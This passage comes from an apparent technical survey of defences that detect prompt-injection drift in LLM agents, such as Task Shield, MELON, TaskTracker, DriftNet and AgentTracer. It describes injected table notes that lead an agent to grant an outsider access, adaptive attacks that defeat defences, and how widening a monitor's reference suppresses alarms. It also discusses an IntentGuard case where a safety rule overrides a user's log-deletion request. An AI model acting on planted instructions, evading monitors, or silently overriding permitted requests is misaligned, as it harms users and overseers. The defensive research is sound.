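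These choices are reasonable for AgentTether, which is a reliability tool. Zhao and colleagues tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking, with no attacker. When guidance was given only at the start of a retry, the share of 173 retries that still followed it fell from 99% to 71% by the fifth tool call, and below half by the thirteenth. With guidance alone, the agent completed 60.2% of 123 tasks it had previously failed, and adding checks during the run raised this to 69.1%. Those checks include tests for repeated calls and missing steps, so the gain does not show that the similarity score helps by itself.

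The *Intent Drift Score*, from *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, applies a broader score to whole conversations. It combines semantic, structural and temporal signals into one number that is "prefix-monotone". For a drift score, this would normally mean that the number never falls as the conversation gets longer:

IDS(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) ≤ IDS(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₊₁)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the first *t* turns. A monitor can update such a score after each turn, and later good behaviour cannot erase an alarm. However, a user who changes the subject on purpose would raise the score permanently unless the monitor also replaced its reference. The score had a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and identified drift earlier than measures based on word overlap. Those results show agreement with people about whether a conversation has strayed, not about whether someone authorised an action.

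Similarity in meaning between an action and the user's request is a poor test of whether the action is authorised. Suppose the user asks the agent to give an analyst access to the customers table. The descriptions of a grant to the analyst and a grant to an attacker can differ only in the address, so they will probably get similar scores. A necessary step, such as looking up the dashboard's identifier, may have little in common with the request. A prohibited action may have a lot in common with it, since "check the customers table but don't share it" is close in topic to a call that shares the table. The agent may also copy an attacker's text into a call's arguments, which gives the attacker some influence over the score. Similarity scores can help decide which actions to examine more closely, but a separate check has to establish who may receive what.

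### Judges that ask whether an action serves the task

A language-model judge can take account of such details. In *The Task Shield*, by Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), the judge checks whether an instruction contributes to something the user wants, rather than whether it looks harmful.

Task Shield uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's messages and store them in a set, *T*. It then extracts instructions from the agent's messages, the proposed tool calls and the tool outputs. For each such instruction *e* and each user instruction *t*, the model gives a score *s*(*e*, *t*) from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means a direct contribution, intermediate values mean an indirect but helpful step, and 0 means no contribution. The scores are added up:

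*S*(*e*) = Σ *s*(*e*, *t*), over all *t* in *T*

Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned only if *S*(*e*) = 0. It then stops the call, if there is one, and sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the user's goals.

In the data-quality task, *T* contains the check and the summary. The grant contributes to neither, so a correct judge scores it 0 for both and Task Shield stops it. But a score of even 0.1 for either goal would let the grant through. Because no score is negative, adding an instruction to *T* can only make it easier for an action to pass. A request for "any related audit steps" would add another goal that the judge could connect to the grant.

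A request can also let a tool's output supply part of the reference, as in the earlier example of a file of instructions. Jia and colleagues give the example of a to-do list. Task Shield should accept the list's entries as part of what the user wants, so it could also accept an entry that an attacker had added.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent also completed 69.79% of users' tasks under attack, up from 50.08%. With Task Shield, the attack succeeded most often in the banking setting, at 6.25%. With GPT-4o mini as both agent and judge, attack success fell from 27.19% to 2.23%. Jia and colleagues ran each task once.

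They also tested the parts separately on the Slack tasks with GPT-4o mini. Without protection, 57.14% of the attacks succeeded. Checking only the agent's tool calls reduced this to 7.62%, checking only the tool outputs to 4.76%, and checking both to 0.95%. The output check can warn the agent before it acts on an injected instruction, and the call check is the last chance to stop the agent if it still tries to. However, the output check exposes the judge to the attacker's text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that extraction or scoring may fail if the judge is weak or an attacker probes it.

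AlignmentCheck, which had high precision in Microsoft's comparison, is part of the LlamaFirewall toolkit. Shavit describes it as a second language model that audits the agent's reasoning. Reasoning can reveal a new goal before the agent acts on it, but the agent produces that reasoning after reading outside content, so it may repeat the attacker's justification.

### The backup command and the limits of purpose

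Judging an action by its purpose can prevent false alarms as well as attacks. *IntentGuard*, a 2026 AAAI workshop paper by Cong, Qiao and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that has to clean up files and free disk space. The agent proposes to copy the temporary directory to a backup. A fixed rule about permissions marks this command as unsafe, but IntentGuard accepts it because a backup is a sensible part of the clean-up.

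The system stores the user's prompt word for word and applies two sets of checks. Its Plan Gate checks the agent's whole plan for malicious intent and for departures from the original task. Its Tool Gate assesses the risk of each tool and then checks the last five calls for harmful combinations. If a check fails, the agent can usually rewrite the plan up to twice.

Cong and colleagues tested it on the Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents in ten fields, using GPT-4o as both the agent and the judge.

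| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.45% | 17.30% | 79.00% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general content filter | 8.57% | 41.63% | 73.00% |
| IntentGuard | 6.15% | 58.33% | 75.75% |

IntentGuard's main advantage over the content filter was that the agent finished more of its tasks. In a separate test with one type of attack, removing the comparison between plan and task raised attack success from 4.75% to 26.25%. Removing any other single check had a much smaller effect. IntentGuard added about five seconds per task and roughly tripled the number of language-model calls.

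Agents with IntentGuard did worst in system administration, the field of the backup example, where they completed only 3.5% of tasks. Agents with a defence that paraphrases the user's prompt completed no more of these tasks, so IntentGuard may not be the only cause of the low rate, but Cong and colleagues suspect that command-style tasks make intent harder to extract and compare.

In another of their examples, a user asks the agent to free disk space by deleting all the logs in a system directory. The Tool Gate rejects the deletion, and the agent rewrites its plan to work only in the user's cache directory. Cong and colleagues count this as a success that matches the original intent. The new plan serves the purpose of freeing space but doesn't follow the instruction to delete the logs. Refusing to delete system logs may be wise, but it is still a safety rule overriding the request, and a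 user who needed those particular files removed would want to know.

The same latitude can help an attacker. Many actions could contribute to "cleaning up" a server, and a backup to an unfamiliar destination might look as sensible as one to the usual disk. A judge needs limits on destinations, recipients and data as well as the general purpose. When the user has stated such limits, scope predicates can express them exactly.

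### Sending only the unclear cases to a judge

Rules are fast and consistent but miss legitimate exceptions. A language-model judge can recognise those exceptions, but it costs more to run and can be persuaded to give the wrong verdict. Some systems therefore call the judge only when the rules are inconclusive.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) derives its rules from past runs. For each action, the system records which information-gathering tools the agent used beforehand and whether each argument came from the user's prompt or an earlier tool output. It allows patterns, or flows, that occurred only in harmless runs and blocks those that occurred only in attacks. A judge decides the rest, which are flows that are new or occurred in both kinds of run.

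The origin of an argument can distinguish a legitimate action from an attack. In the data-quality example, an agent that checks a table and then grants access may be doing either. Agent-Sentry records two different flows if the analyst's address came from the user's prompt and the attacker's address came from the table. But if the legitimate job requires the agent to look up the analyst's address with a tool, the flows can look the same, and the judge has to decide whether the action is legitimate.

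Sequeira and colleagues extended AgentDojo to build a test set of 1,455 harmless and 5,278 attack traces. After learning from all of them, Agent-Sentry allowed 94.6% of the harmless traces and missed 9.5% of the attacks. After learning from half, it allowed 79.6% and missed 7.5%. Each test included the traces used for learning, so the figures overstate how well the system would handle entirely new work.

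The system became slightly worse at stopping attacks as it learned from more traces. The additional harmless runs included some flows that had previously appeared only in attacks, so the system stopped blocking those flows automatically and passed them to the judge, which sometimes made mistakes. After the system had learned from all the traces, 62% of the banking traces and 70% of the Slack traces still needed the judge, and all the remaining errors were the judge's.

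Shavit uses the judge more narrowly, to review only the calls that the intent graph flags. The graph checks every call except the exempted reads, and a reasoning model called the "guardian" can clear the flagged ones. The guardian can also run short expressions to check a fact, such as whether a recipient's name appears in the request. With checks on tools and arguments and with local reads exempt, it cleared 7 of 28 flagged harmless calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones. The share of harmless tasks with a flag fell from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the median decision took 3.6 seconds.

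The guardian cannot catch an attack that the rules have allowed, but the most it can do by mistake is remove a flag. Agent-Sentry's judge has much more influence because it decides most cases in at least two of the four settings. An operator who expects attackers to target the judge has a reason to prefer the guardian's narrower role, if the graph's false alarms are tolerable.

### What the judge should receive, and what it should rate

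The question a judge is asked can be chosen separately from the input it is given, and Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) show how much the question matters in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts, of which 2,828 involve prompt injection. To make these 2,828, they cut AgentDojo runs off where the injected text arrived and had Google's Gemma 4 model write three kinds of continuation. In the first two, the agent carries out the attacker's task, either alongside the user's task or in place of it. In the third, it refuses the attacker's task and finishes the user's.

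The harmful and harmless versions therefore contain the same injected text and differ only in the agent's behaviour. A monitor that reacts to the text will flag them all, including those where an attack was attempted but the agent did not drift.

| Material given to the monitor (Gemma 4) | What it rates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and tool outputs | Likelihood of a harmful goal | 0.511 |
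| The same, plus the agent's action | The agent's action | 0.852 |
| Full history | Intent of the tasks taken together | 0.521 |
| Full history | The agent's current action | 0.985 |
| The agent's current message only | The agent's action | 0.921 |

The two monitors with the full history give the cleanest comparison because they had access to the same material. Asking about the agent's current action raised AUROC from about chance to 0.985. The rise from 0.511 to 0.852 could be due to the new question or the new information, since that monitor received both.

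Timing also improved. Pramod and colleagues define a window from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, the action-rating monitor with full history raised its first flag inside this window in 94.9% of the injection cases. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the best alarm threshold using the test data.

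Rating actions does not remove every error. In another part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. On most of the models tested, action-rating monitors flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused as soon as the harm became apparent. The benchmark also measures harm in general and gives monitors no separate statement of the task, so its results are better evidence of where a judge should look than of how well it can apply a reference.

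In these results, the monitor with the full history did better than the one with only the agent's current message. This advantage may not hold against attacks that also try to persuade the monitor, which could reach it through the tool outputs in the full history. The attacks tested here were written only to redirect the agent. Pramod and colleagues caution that good performance on the benchmark does not establish robustness against an intentional adversary.

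Two deployed checkers described in the previous section, Chrome's User Alignment Critic and Claude Code's classifier, take the more cautious approach of working without unfiltered outside content. Agent-Sentry's judge and Shavit's guardian do the same.

Outside text can still reach such a judge through the arguments of tool calls. An agent that has read a malicious email may copy part of it into a message it tries to send, and the judge will see that message. Sequeira and colleagues state that their restricted input introduces no new attack surface, but this claim is too strong if the judge receives complete calls. Shavit tells the guardian to treat arguments as untrusted data, but acknowledges that an attacker could still target it with a payload designed to persuade it. Shavit did not test such attacks.

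Withholding tool outputs from the judge also hides where a value came from, as noted earlier for Claude Code's classifier. Agent-Sentry records where arguments came from, and a similar record could partly solve this problem. Ordinary code could trace each value and give the judge only its source, not the surrounding text. This would distinguish a value taken from a trusted directory from one taken from a customer comment field, but it would not help if an attacker could alter the directory.

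The available evidence suggests that a judge should rate the agent's proposed action using the user's request, the earlier tool calls and, where possible, the source of each argument. Many decisions don't require raw outside text. When one does, asking the user is safer than showing the judge a document that an attacker may have written.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, which are not tailored to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares fixed attacks with adaptive ones, in which the attacker observes the outcome and revises the injection. It tests seven existing defences on two small open models.

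On Qwen3-4B, the most effective attack against each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points from fixed to adaptive attacks. Some defences that had looked strong against fixed attacks, including MELON, let through up to half of the adaptive ones. Wang, Li and Tian's survey counts MELON as a form of intent anchoring.

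The size of the increase is uncertain. He and colleagues measured fixed attacks on 420 cases but, because of the cost, ran adaptive attacks on only 40 of them, which they describe as vulnerable. If those 40 were already easier to attack, part of the increase comes from how they were selected.

He and colleagues think the defences fail partly because they look for signs of an injection in the retrieved text or in the agent's response to it. An attacker can change those signs and keep the same goal. The researchers argue that a defence should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's task, which stays the same however the attacker words the injection.

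Their own defence, RETA, trains the agent to reason after each tool output about whether its next calls are consistent with the user's request. The training uses varied simulated attacks and rewards the agent both for rejecting the attacker's task and for completing the user's. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time on both models, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75%.

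This supports the principle of comparing actions with the task, but it does not show that a separate judge working from a written prompt would resist attacks equally well. RETA changes the agent itself, and its training against varied attacks may account for much of the gain. Task Shield, as Jia and colleagues published it, scores each tool call against the user's instructions and stops those that score zero. He and colleagues group it with defences that rely on prompting and argue that it never checks whether the next action follows from the task, which does not fit the published design. Task Shield was not among the seven defences in the comparison, and Jia and colleagues used fixed attacks, so neither study shows how well it withstands an attacker who adapts.

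In the attacks He and colleagues studied, the attacker could change what the agent's tools returned but not the user's task. RETA's low rates therefore apply to an agent that reasons from the user's real request.

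## Detecting drift from model internals, repeated runs and whole trajectories

The monitors described so far compare the agent's actions with a statement or profile of the task. Other detectors look for the effects of an injection in the model's internal state, in what the agent does when it is rerun without the user's request, or in the order of the agent's steps. These detectors still need a baseline, which an attacker may be able to influence instead.

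### TaskTracker: the model's state before and after reading

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used activations to build TaskTracker, an early detector of this kind. It takes one snapshot after the model has processed only the user's task, and another after the model has processed the task together with the retrieved text. Both times, a template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. TaskTracker records the activations of the last input token, before the model writes anything. The activation difference is

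Δ = Act(task + retrieved text) − Act(task)

A linear probe turns this difference into a probability that the text contains an injected instruction. It multiplies each number in Δ by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

*p* = σ(**w** · Δ + *b*)

The researchers trained the probe on questions paired with paragraphs, and inserted a second task into some of the paragraphs. The training tasks were harmless, but the test set also included malicious instructions and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On all six open models tested, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layer, compared with only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer.

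The probe seems to respond to instructions rather than to a change of topic. In one test, the attacked paragraphs told the model to answer a question, and the clean paragraphs contained the same question as part of the prose, followed by its answer. On the one model tested, probes on early layers did little better than chance, but probes on later layers separated attacked from clean paragraphs with an AUROC of about 0.99. On a harder private dataset with longer documents, several languages and tool use, the AUROC fell to 0.934, and retraining raised it to 0.989.

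Activation differences were about the same size whether or not the model carried out the injected task. TaskTracker therefore detects that the model has registered an outside instruction, even if no drift follows.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested injections disguised as a further step towards the user's task. They used a second detector here, a small network trained to place clean text close to the user's task and text containing an injection far from it.

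| Model | Distance, clean text | Distance, ordinary injection | Distance, injection disguised as a step of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.55 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The disguise made almost no difference, which is encouraging because a judge might accept the same claim as a reason to approve the action. However, the user's task itself never contained an injection, so the first snapshot was always sound.

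### Probing an agent's hidden states

Most of TaskTracker's tests involved a single question about a document, but an agent may encounter an injection many steps into a job, mixed with ordinary tool output. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested linear probes in this setting. The probe uses the activations just before the agent responds, without subtracting an earlier snapshot, so its baseline is what it learned from examples of clean and injected runs.

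The researchers labelled a turn positive if the most recent tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Their data came from AgentDojo runs that combined four system prompts, four settings and six attack styles. They trained the probes on eight of these combinations. The strictest test used 16 others, in which the system prompt, setting and attack style were all absent from the training data. Across eight open-weight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test data to choose which layer to report for each model.

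The signal also remained detectable under two attempts to defeat it, with AUROC at or above 0.956 on both models tested. In one, a language model rewrote the injection repeatedly until the agent obeyed. In the other, the injected text contained an instruction not to represent awareness of the attack internally. Neither attack used the probe's score to guide the rewriting, so an attacker who could query the probe might do better.

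As with TaskTracker, an alarm means the agent has been exposed to an injection. GLM-5.2, one of the largest models tested, carried out the attacker's task in only 0.4% of the runs that contained an injection, so halting it at every correct alarm would almost always be unnecessary.

Dong and colleagues therefore used the probe to trigger a warning instead of a block. When the probe's score passes 0.5, the system inserts a short passage about injections at the start of the model's reasoning, and does so again for the next three turns. On the hardest AgentDojo combinations, this cut attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. The agent completed 69.1% of clean tasks, compared with 65.6% with no defence and 54.3% when the system inserted the passage at every turn. Inserting it at every turn stopped nearly as many attacks, so the probe helped mainly by keeping the warning out of ordinary work.

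### MELON: running the agent without the request

Another approach is to test whether an action depends on the user's request at all. If an injection has taken over, the agent should choose much the same action without the request, because the instruction comes from the tool output. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a detector on this idea. Formally, with user task *T*, earlier actions *A* and tool outputs *O*, a successful attack gives

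P(next action | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ P(next action | *O*)

In a harmless run, the same action should be much less likely without *T* and *A*.

At each step, MELON runs the model a second time to get a "masked" action. For this run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools, removes the record of earlier actions, and joins all the tool outputs into one text. If the model still produces a tool call, MELON stores that call in a cache without executing it. It then computes the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance defined earlier) between the embeddings of each call from the original run and every call in the cache, and raises an alarm if any pair's similarity exceeds a set threshold.

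Zhu and colleagues did not test the data-quality task, but their algorithm would pass the agent's first call, which reads the customers table, because there is no tool output yet. Suppose the agent then posts its summary before following the planted note.

| Latest tool output | Call in the original run | Call in the masked run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers table, with the planted note | Post the summary | Grant access to the outside address | No match; the grant goes into the cache |
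| Confirmation from the dashboard | Grant access to the outside address | None needed | Match with the cached grant; alarm before the call runs |

The cache is necessary because the masked run has no summary to write and may reach the attacker's task sooner. If the agent ignores the note and only posts the summary, the cached grant has no match and MELON raises no alert. This makes MELON closer to a drift detector than the two activation probes are. Zhu and colleagues considered flagging every tool call in the masked run but decided against it because it would interrupt agents that had resisted an attack.

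On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON combined with a defence that adds text to the user's prompt limited attack success to 0.32%, and the agent completed 68.72% of user tasks. Those attacks were fixed in advance. The adaptive attacks by He and colleagues, described in the previous section, succeeded much more often against MELON.

Harmless calls can repeat too. Given nothing but tool outputs, a model may treat them as examples to continue and produce a plausible call that the user also wanted. The neutral task reduces this problem. Two further cases follow from the design:

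- **The content contains legitimate instructions.** Suppose the table's owner has added a comment asking for a summary on the dashboard after every check. The masked run may then post a summary, which matches the summary the user asked for.
- **A wanted call resembles an unwanted one.** Suppose the user asks the agent to give an analyst access, and the table also contains the attacker's note. As with other similarity scores, the analyst's grant may match the attacker's in the cache.

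Zhu and colleagues argue that the cache adds no false alarms, because a match suggests that the agent is following instructions from tool output. But the alarm is still false if the user wanted the agent to follow those instructions.

### DriftNet: labelling every step

A successful attack also leaves a pattern in the log. The agent works normally, reads the planted text, and then starts doing something else. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a small model to find this pattern, using their AgentDrift dataset of 12,536 runs, with a label on each of their 71,024 steps.

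DriftNet turns each step into text containing the agent's reasoning, the tool, its arguments and its output. A ready-made sentence encoder converts this text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email addresses and web links in the arguments, including whether they are outside the user's known contacts and organisation. In the data-quality example, these four numbers would be zero when the agent reads the table, and some would rise when it grants access to the outside address.

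A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, then processes the whole sequence in both directions. It has under two million parameters and outputs a verdict on the run and, for each step, one of AgentDrift's four labels (benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection). Reading in both directions helps because a later grant can show that an earlier tool output took effect.

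The test set contained 1,722 runs of tasks that did not appear in training. DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 runs, which gives an F1 score of 0.983. It flagged none of the 218 runs in which the agent resisted an injection. It marked the injection point exactly in 98.7% of the attacked runs. The comparison below is with a simple classifier that counts features such as outside recipients and suspicious keywords.

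| Type of attack | Runs | Caught by simple classifier | Caught by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the injection serves the attacker | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% |
| The agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% |
| The agent obeys only after further normal steps | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% |

The advantage is greatest when a few bad steps occur in an otherwise normal run. Most of the 12 misses involved only internal operations, such as freezing a card or moving an email, so there was no outside address to notice. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction, so the data may be partly at fault. DriftNet was also very confident in most of its mistakes, so moving the threshold would not correct them.

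These scores may not carry over to real agents, because all the runs came from a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, and are only 3 to 11 steps long. The dataset's invented users and companies also tend to recur in the same category of run, so a lookup table that only recognises them classifies 86.9% of runs correctly. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that the sentence encoder could exploit this shortcut. The shortcut cannot explain how DriftNet locates the injection within a run, so the 98.7% is more convincing than the F1 score. The evaluation did not include an attacker who knows about the detector.

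### AgentTracer: working back from a known incident

Investigators often start with one suspicious action and need to find its cause. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads a software release and uploads it to a code repository. An injection on the release page gets the agent to register the attacker's access key and later to clear its own memory. The memory-clearing call triggers an audit, but finding the key is more urgent because someone has to revoke it.

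AgentTracer works in four steps:

1. It finds the suspicious call in the log and goes back to the user request that preceded it.
2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to build a graph of which request, document or result led to each tool call.
3. It compares each call with what the user authorised, checking the action, its target and any constraints.
4. It follows the unauthorised calls backwards from the incident. If the trail ends at outside content, it reports that content as the source of the injection.

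For the third step, a language model uses a knowledge base of common operations to expand the user's request into an "authorization space". A request to send a report, for example, also authorises finding and reading the report. In the data-quality example, the grant would fall outside this space, and the trail would lead back to the customers table.

Yao and colleagues collected logs of successful attacks from two benchmarks and mixed them with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 ordinary tool calls. They tested 300 attacks from each benchmark.

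| Benchmark | Attack recognised | Injection point found | Share of attack calls recovered | Share of recovered calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | 98.67% | 93.33% | 89.24% | 91.11% |
| InjecAgent | 96.00% | 95.00% | 91.25% | 96.00% |

In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the injection point in 94% of cases, while the best alternative found it in 76%. The researchers had to rebuild some of the alternatives from their published descriptions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

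Each test began with a known incident caused by an injection, so the results do not show how often AgentTracer would detect an attack without being given an incident, or how often it would blame an injection for an agent's own mistake. A separate check of 100 logs without injections covered only the comparison with the user's request. Of the 394 links in the graphs for those logs, 25 were real departures by the agent and 13 were false alarms. Yao and colleagues did not run the final traceback on these logs, so it could still blame an innocent document for an agent's own error, though only if the trail reaches outside content.

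### Which detectors depend on the written reference

All five papers assume that the attacker cannot alter the user's request or instructions, and none tested a widened reference, so the following assessment is inferred from their designs. It distinguishes a reference that has become too broad from a baseline that already contains the attacker's text.

| Detector | Baseline | If the reference is too broad but the planted text is still in a tool output | What would corrupt the baseline |
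|---|---|---|---|
| TaskTracker | Activations after the user's task alone | Probably still works | Planted text in the input before the first snapshot |
| Hidden-state probe | Training examples of clean and injected tool results | Probably still works | Mislabelled training examples |
| MELON | The agent's calls without the user's request | Works if the planted text prompts the call by itself | Planted text in the part that MELON masks |
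| DriftNet | Training examples and a contact list | Probably still works | The attacker's address in the contact list |
| AgentTracer | What the user's request authorises | Fails if the request covers the attacker's action | Planted text in the request |

AgentTracer is the clearest case. If the data-quality request also says "and complete any related audit steps", the comparison may mark the grant as authorised. If it does, the traceback has no unauthorised call to follow, and AgentTracer reports no injection, even though the investigator has pointed it to the right action. AgentTracer's results depend heavily on this comparison. When Yao and colleagues replaced it with a language model's direct judgment of each call, the share of injection points it found fell from 91% to 64%.

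TaskTracker would compare the model's activations for the broader request with its activations for the same request plus the table. The planted note is still an instruction in the retrieved text, and the disguise test suggests that it would still change the activations a lot. But if the user had pasted the note into the request, both snapshots would contain it and most of the difference would cancel out. The same would happen if the system took its first snapshot mid-session, after the agent had read the note.

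The hidden-state probe does not need an early snapshot, but its training labels cover only the latest tool result. If the agent reads the note, copies it into a plan and acts on the plan after several clean results, the labels mark those later turns as negative. The probe may have raised an alarm when the note arrived, so a monitor would need to retain that alarm for longer than the three turns used in Dong and colleagues' defence.

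In some models, the probe's signal might also depend on the user's request. The researchers asked each model about 128 possible descriptions of its situation and compared the answers with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the description that best matched the scores was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For Kimi-K3, it was the risk of following embedded instructions "rather than the user's original task". A broad request could therefore weaken the signal more in Kimi-K3 than in Qwen3-8B, although these matches are only correlations.

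MELON removes the user's request from the masked run, so broad wording in the request does not affect that run. If the note contains an instruction to grant access, both runs should still produce the grant. MELON can miss planted text that works only in combination with the request. For example, a table comment might only list an outside address as the contact for audits. The model has no reason to act on that comment during the neutral task, but it does when the user asks it to complete the audit steps. The grant then appears only in the original run, and MELON treats it as something the user wanted.

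DriftNet does not take the user's request as input, so broadening the request cannot directly change its verdict. Its only information about the task comes from the agent's steps, including the agent's reasoning. An agent that believes the grant is part of an audit will write that in its reasoning, which could make the step look more ordinary. The outside address would still count against the step, unless someone had added that address to the contacts.

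Methods that ignore the user's request, such as MELON and the activation probes, are also more likely to mistake a wanted instruction for an attack. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the file legitimately supplies the payee and the amount. AgentTracer accepts only the details or steps that the user asked the file to provide, and does not extend this permission to other documents that the file mentions. MELON and the probes have no equivalent rule, so they are better used alongside a judge than in place of one. If the judge approves a high-risk action just after a probe has flagged the latest tool result, the operator has a reason to check the reference before the action runs.

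### Access, cost and timing

The activation methods need access to the model's internals, which users of closed models do not have. Dong and colleagues fed other models' recorded runs to Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's probe, which did about as well as each model's own probe. A company might therefore be able to monitor a closed agent with a small open model, although the test used only runs from open models.

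TaskTracker needs two passes over the input but generates no text, and the hidden-state probe uses activations that the model computes anyway. MELON takes more compute because the model must generate an extra action at every step. DriftNet takes little compute but needs a reliable contact list. AgentTracer needs the agent's reasoning records, which some products do not expose. When Yao and colleagues linked calls by their order in the log instead of by the recorded reasoning, the share of injection points found fell from 91% to 74%.

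The probes and MELON can raise an alarm before the next tool call runs. DriftNet could in principle score a run in progress, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested it only on completed logs. AgentTracer starts after an incident. In the data-quality example, DriftNet or AgentTracer could help the operator find the planted note and revoke the outside address's access, but couldn't recover customer data that the attacker had already copied.

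## How an injection can widen the reference

A monitor with a widened reference allows more than the user or operator authorised. An attacker who can widen the reference does not need to hide an action from the monitor, because the monitor will treat that action as part of the task.

### Why widening can only remove alarms

Let *U* be all the actions an agent could take, and let A(*R*) be the actions that a monitor allows under reference *R*. The monitor raises an alarm for everything else, which is the set *U* \ A(*R*). Suppose an injection changes the reference to *R*′, which allows everything that *R* allowed and possibly more:

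A(*R*) ⊆ A(*R*′)

An action outside A(*R*′) must then also be outside A(*R*), so

*U* \ A(*R*′) ⊆ *U* \ A(*R*)

Widening the reference from *R* to *R*′ can therefore only remove alarms. It removes those for actions in A(*R*′) \ A(*R*), so the attacker needs the desired action to be in that set.

In the data-quality example, the user's task is "check and summarise". If the monitor instead works from "support the audit of this table", checking the table and posting a summary both still pass, because they are plausible parts of an audit.

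| Tool call | "Check and summarise" | "Support the audit of this table" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customers table | Allow | Allow |
| Post the summary | Allow | Allow |
| Grant an outside address access to the table | Alarm | May allow |
| Read the payroll table | Alarm | Alarm |

On a fixed set of recorded runs, widening the reference can lower the false alarm rate but cannot raise it, so an operator who tracks the number of alerts may think the monitor has improved.

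The derivation compares two references on the same actions. In a live session, a blocked agent may try a different action, so the two runs can diverge after the first block. If the monitor's decisions also depend on earlier steps, the inclusion has to hold for every possible history.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison of sets to control an agent's permissions. Its reference is a set of rules about tool names and arguments. When a language model proposes new rules, a solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can be true together) compares the calls that the old and new rules allow. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones already allowed, the update is a narrowing and takes effect automatically. If they allow all the old calls and more, the update is an expansion and needs approval. An update could also add one call and remove another.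 Progent guarantees that, without approval, the agent's range of action can only shrink, so a mixed update like this must need approval too.

### Judges and similarity scores

A language-model judge gives each action a verdict or a score, which can vary with the wording of the reference, rather than checking it against an exact set of allowed actions. A broader task description will usually make the judge more lenient, but may not do so for every action. The judge might still flag any grant to an outside address, or it might treat the word "audit" as suspicious and judge every action more strictly.

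How closely a monitor follows the set logic depends on what it computes. With Task Shield, an extra goal can only make it easier for an action to pass, provided the existing scores stay the same. With a similarity score, an extra goal can raise or lower an action's score, because the new text moves the embedding of the whole reference. In the invented example below, the original reference is (2, 2, 1), as in the earlier cosine distance example, and the wider one is (4, 1, 3).

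| Action | Embedding | Distance from original reference | Distance from wider reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the table | (2, 1, 2) | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Post the summary | (1, 2, 2) | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Grant outside access | (2, −1, 2) | 0.56 | 0.15 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.2, the original reference flags only the grant. The wider reference misses the grant and flags the summary instead. Widening helps the attacker here, but it also causes a false alarm that might lead someone to investigate.

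### Widening, replacing the task and deceiving the judge

An attacker can also defeat a monitor by replacing the task or by deceiving the judge. These attacks leave different evidence behind.

| Attack | What changes | The user's own work | A later check of the log against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening | The reference covers more actions | Passes | Finds nothing wrong |
| Replacing the task | The reference covers a different task | Sets off alarms | Flags the user's own actions |
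| Deceiving the judge | The judge gives a wrong verdict | Passes | Can find the attacker's action |

If planted text misleads a judge into treating a grant as part of "check and summarise", a better judge or a human reviewer can still correct the verdict, because the reference is intact. If the injection has widened the reference to "support the audit of this table", a better judge doesn't help, because the grant fits that reference. Someone has to notice that the user never asked for an audit.

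### Declaring the intent after reading planted text

An agent that declares its own intent can widen the reference if it has already read the attacker's text. Sinha and Zaharia warn of this in their account of the data-quality agent. The planted note cannot influence the declaration if the agent makes it before opening the customers table, but an agent that opens the table first may include the fictitious audit in its declared purpose.

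*Arbiter*, a small open-source firewall for tool calls, shows how much a single word in a declaration can matter. According to its repository, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the code under human supervision, so Arbiter illustrates a possible design but is not evidence of common practice.

According to the *Drift Detection* guide, Arbiter labels each tool call as a read, write, delete or administrative operation based on the tool's name. It also assigns each session to a tier based on keywords in the session's declared intent.

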